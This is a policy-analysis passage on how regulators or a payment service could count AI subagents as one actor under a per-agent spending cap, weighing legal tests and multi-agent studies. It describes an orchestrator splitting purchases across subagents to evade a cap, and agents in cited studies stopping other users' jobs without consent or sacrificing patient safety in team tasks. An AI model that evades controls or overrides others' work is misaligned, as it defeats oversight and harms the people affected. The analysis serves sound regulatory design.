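|---|---|---|
| Common control | The 17 it started | $16,200 |
| Power plus exposure | The same 17, through the company | $16,200 |
| Acting in concert | Up to 20, depending on the messages | Up to $18,900 |
| Same weights and same principal | The 12 with its model | $11,700 |
| Purpose | All 20 if it split the work to avoid the cap, otherwise none | $18,900 or $900 |

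The payment service needs to prove only the easiest link, because joining even one subagent to the orchestrator brings the total to $1,800. The regulator with the 30 percent cap, by contrast, had to prove all three links to the investor. The choice of test matters more if a group has its own limit. A group limit of $15,000 would be breached under the common control test but not under the test based on shared weights.

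### Who can instruct, fund or stop the subagents

Under a common control test, the payment service would group together agents that the same person or system can instruct, fund or stop. Access permissions show who can instruct an agent, server logs show which agent started which, and payment records show whose money the agents spent. As in American reviews of foreign investment, the power to control an agent would count even if it had never been used. AULA, a published proposal for registering AI agents, comes close to this test because it treats an agent and everything the agent has created as one collection.

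The test is too broad if any one of these powers is enough to establish control. A cloud provider can stop every agent on its computers, and a developer can change how later versions of its model behave, but neither chooses what the company buys. The American investment rules solve a similar problem by exempting certain vetoes that only protect an investor. A rule for AI could likewise ignore a mere power to stop an agent and require some power to choose what the agent does.

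Underreach is more likely with the outside service. The orchestrator has no permissions on that service's systems, but the service's three agents might still buy exactly what the orchestrator tells them to. Evidence of this would be in the service's files.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings that differ in who could obtain such evidence. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, which could require them to share records. The third is an open environment such as the public internet, where no central authority could order anyone to hand over logs.

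Accountants consolidate an entity only with a party that has both power over it and exposure to its gains and losses. This test would exclude the cloud provider, which loses nothing if the company buys the wrong desks. It would also exclude the three outside agents, because their owner bears the cost if prices rise. It would include them if the company repaid whatever they spent and the orchestrator chose each item. Contracts and payment records would provide the evidence.

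But software has no profits or losses of its own. The company is exposed to the gains and losses from its agents' work, so the accounting test groups the 17 subagents with the company, along with any unrelated agents it uses for payroll or travel. That grouping is right for a limit on what a company can spend through AI, but too broad for a limit meant to contain a single faulty system.

### Acting alike without acting together

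Under a concert test, the service would look for an understanding among the agents and a common aim. AI agents often leave better evidence of both than people do. The Takeover Panel had to get Dave King's emails from his brokers, whereas the company may have every message its agents exchanged. The test could also cover the three outside agents if they knew of a plan to keep each purchase under the cap and went along with it. The test would miss agents that coordinate without messages.

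It could also wrongly treat similar conduct as coordination. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari gave each agent in a group of 16, all running the same model, one computing job. Each agent could send its job to server A, which handled six jobs per round, or server B, which handled two. The agents could not exchange messages, but they all saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, every agent first chose A, the ten that A turned away all switched to B, and the eight that B turned away all went back to A.

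The same model had responded to the same information, though an observer might easily suspect an agreement. Under the reasoning of the Wood Pulp judgment, collusion was not the only plausible explanation.

Another of their experiments shows a problem with the American "plus factors", one of which is conduct that would go against a firm's interests if it were competing. Nine agents remained, and all saw a record of a successful request at A. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine chose A in each of 24 runs, so the servers completed six jobs instead of a possible eight. An agent had a two-thirds chance of success at A but would certainly have succeeded at B. Each agent acted against its own interest without any agreement, and an agreement would have served them better.

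When Ezaki and colleagues gave the agents in a group different numbers, without saying what the numbers were for, the agents' choices spread out in two of the models. An authority could similarly test whether shared training explains a pattern of choices by rerunning the agents with small, irrelevant differences between them. If the pattern disappears, a secret understanding becomes less likely.

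Different weights do not prove independence either. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that mixing models did not reliably prevent AI sellers from colluding, and that similarity did not make same-model pairs collude more strongly. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested more than 20 models on tasks such as choosing the same option as a partner without communicating. People often do this by picking the option that stands out, and two unrelated models might make the same choice for the same reason.

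### Same weights, same principal

An authority could avoid much of this investigation by presuming that agents with the same weights and the same principal are one actor. It could verify the weights with a digital fingerprint of the model file and identify the principal from the account. The presumption in the Akzo case, that a parent directs a subsidiary it fully owns, puts the burden of proof on the party with the evidence, and this one would too. The company could rebut it by showing that two groups of agents had separate instructions, budgets and memories, could not contact each other, and answered to different employees.

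The comparison with Akzo is weaker than it looks, because full ownership gives a parent the power to direct its subsidiary, but identical weights do not give one copy of a model power over another. The power to direct the copies comes from their shared principal. Shared weights only make the copies more likely to react alike.

Requiring both conditions prevents the worst overreach, since a test based on weights alone would group together a million strangers who use the same model. But the presumption does not cover the five subagents that run on another developer's model, even though the orchestrator directs them in exactly the same way. A company could also avoid the presumption by mixing models or opening a second account. The presumption would work best as a shortcut alongside the common control test.

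Shared weights matter more if the cap exists to limit the damage from a defect. If a flaw in the model makes it overpay, all 13 agents running it will probably overpay, even if they never communicate. A regulator with that aim might reasonably add up the spending of copies that belong to different principals.

### Did anyone split the work to avoid the cap?

A purpose test works like a general anti-avoidance rule. The subagents' spending would be added together if the orchestrator used 20 of them because one agent could spend only $1,000, but not if it used them because 20 kinds of equipment needed 20 searches. The evidence of purpose would be the company's instructions, the orchestrator's written plans and the timing of the purchases.

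Purpose is already hard to prove for people, and a model's account of its own reasons may be unreliable. *Who Leads and Who Collects* urges care in interpreting such explanations. There may also be no purpose to find. Reid and colleagues describe the risk that a group of agents acquires abilities that no single agent has and no principal approved, and a purpose test would miss such a group.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system influences something in a goal-directed way only if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions had different consequences. The payment service could test for this by rerunning the orchestrator with caps of $1,000 and $10,000, and with no cap. If it started 20 subagents under the lowest cap and two under the others, the cap probably caused the split. If it started 20 every time, the work itself probably caused the split.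 Investigators would need to use the same model, instructions and tools each time, and do enough runs to average out chance.

Even a clear result would not settle whether the split was abusive, because an agent may respond to a cap in ways the rule permits. Canadian judges would compare the result with the reason for the rule. If the service capped each agent to limit the service's losses from one malfunctioning system, an orchestrator that directs 17 subagents defeats that aim, whatever anyone intended.

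### Counting everything that would change

A formal alternative does without permissions, contracts and motives. It attributes to an AI system whatever would change if someone replaced its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation:

attributed spending = spending under the actual policy − spending under the replacement.

If the replacement does nothing, nobody starts or hires the 20 subagents, and spending falls from $18,900 to zero. The full $18,900 then counts as the orchestrator's, including what the outside service spent. If the replacement is an ordinary purchasing assistant that would have spent $15,000 on the same goods, only the $3,900 difference counts as the orchestrator's. The choice of replacement can therefore decide the case, just as the choice of baseline affects the penalty on changes in power.

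Published definitions of agency and responsibility could make this idea more precise, although using them to apply a legal cap goes beyond their original purpose. Kenton and colleagues define an agent by the same capacity to adapt when the consequences of its actions change. In their simplest example, a mouse chooses between two squares, and the cheese is in the right-hand one 90 percent of the time. If that falls to 10 percent and the mouse learns of it, it goes left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not move if someone widened the pipe, so it is not an agent.

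Their method also attributes decisions that serve the same objective to one agent. The orchestrator and its 17 subagents could therefore count as one agent if all the subagents pursued the orchestrator's goal, regardless of which models they ran. This is close to the thick identity that Arbel and colleagues want the law to establish.

The number of agents still depends on how much detail the analyst includes. In one common design for learning systems, a "critic" predicts rewards and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues find two agents if their model includes both parts and one if it leaves out the critic, and they regard both descriptions as accurate.

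Responsibility can be a matter of degree. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, set it at

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act in question. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 win, five others would have to switch first, so the degree is 1/6.

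Suppose the 21 agents all buy from one supplier, which runs out of stock if orders exceed $10,000. It takes twelve purchases of $900 to cause the shortage. A single purchase would be decisive only if nine others were removed, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/10. The orchestrator's decision to delegate has a degree of 1, because without it the total would have been only $900. This matches the intuition that the orchestrator bears more responsibility than any subagent.

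But the numbers depend on how the events are modeled. If one variable represents how many subagents the orchestrator starts, changing that variable alone can make a purchase decisive, which raises the purchase's degree of responsibility to 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) acknowledges that disputes about causes are often disputes about the model. In court, each side would have good reason to propose its own model.

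Chockler and Halpern define someone's degree of blame as their expected degree of responsibility, given what they knew. If the company saw a 20 percent chance that the orchestrator would delegate in this way, and no other risk of a shortage, its degree of blame for assigning the task would be 0.2. A court might instead use what the company should have known. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their definitions, so the definitions cannot replace a purpose test.

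### Persuaded people and ordinary customers

Counterfactual attribution identifies hidden arrangements well, but it also attributes far too many other actions to the AI system. If the orchestrator persuades an employee at another firm to spend $900 on a software licence, the purchase counts as the orchestrator's, because the employee would have kept the money if the orchestrator had done nothing. A shop that sells a subagent a desk may order another from its supplier, and that order would count too. So would any purchase a customer made because an AI system recommended it.

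The adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues would exclude some of these effects. The orchestrator would probably behave the same way if the shop never restocked, so the shop's order is incidental. The persuaded employee is different because the orchestrator would have changed its argument if she had reacted differently.

They find the same kind of influence in an example about recommending content. Critics worry that a system rewarded for clicks may push users towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. But if designers build that model from past user data, the system may still adapt to how recommendations change people.

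Even this filter doesn't exclude ordinary customers. An AI seller that adjusts its prices to what customers will pay influences them in a goal-directed way, as a human shopkeeper does, but we wouldn't normally say that the shopkeeper controls the customers' money before they spend it.

A legal rule could stop the chain at a person who makes a free and informed choice. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* notes that the law sometimes treats a third party's deliberate malicious act as an abnormal event that affects who counts as the cause of the harm. Extending this to every free choice would exclude ordinary customers but still include people the AI system had deceived or threatened. The authority would then have to judge how free each choice was, which is the kind of judgement the formula was supposed to avoid. Counterfactual attribution is more useful for finding people and agents to investigate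 than for deciding whose spending counts.

### Do teams of agents behave like one agent?

Agents that are treated as one for the purpose of a limit may not behave as one. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model, testing five Claude models from Anthropic. In the software tests, a team had one manager and eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

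Teams tended to sacrifice more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. With two older models, the gaps were 1 and 5 points. These results did not predict those on the second software task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

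Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder kept to its own part, so teams were less likely to test the whole program or to fix the harm they found. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After adjusting for whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points. The evidence for this explanation is statistical rather than from a direct experiment, and the explanation was much weaker for the recommender.

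They also tried changing how the teams worked. Code reviews did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder it was personally responsible for safety. Putting one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points, more than enough to close the gap. In ten tests about writing consulting proposals, adding an independent ethics lead had a similar effect with Claude Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap.

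A presumption based on shared weights and a shared principal would treat a team of AI agents as one actor if they all ran on the same model and worked for the same user. That is reasonable for a spending cap, since one user directs all the agents. But a regulator that counts a team as one system should also test the agents together, because testing a single copy may reveal little about how the team behaves.

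*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents with different principals, using 77 scenarios in which several users shared a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either one coordinator served all the users, or each user had their own agent. Separate agents generally produced worse results for the group, even when they could exchange messages. With the shared computing budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the best possible result as a coordinator but 30 percent as a team of separate agents. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

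These agents ran the same model and could communicate, but they did not become a single effective actor. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. If the power to stop another agent's work counted as control, the agents in such a team would all control each other.

The study also gives a reason for caution in using messages as evidence of concert. In the scenarios about shared orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Someone sent this request to the agent that placed the order in 94 to 99 percent of completed team runs, but the text available to that agent when it ordered included the request in only 47 to 67 percent. In Eturas, proof that the administrator had sent a message did not prove that a travel agency knew of it. For AI agents, investigators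 may be able to settle this question from logs that show what each agent had received before it acted.

Naming one responsible agent had mixed results here. In the computing-budget task, Claude teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when an extra agent told the others to put the most valuable jobs first. In the shared-order task, letting only a lead agent check out worked about as well as rerunning the failed cases. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73 percent of failed runs for Opus 5 and 62 percent for Sonnet 5. A lead seems to help when no agent is setting priorities, but it can still fail if it hasn't read its messages.

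A law could require every team of agents to have a named lead, which would also give investigators a place to start. But a company could comply by naming an agent that cannot change anything, much as an investor can put shares in a nominee's name. The law would therefore also have to specify the lead's powers, such as the ability to change any file, which the safety lead in the sepsis tests had.
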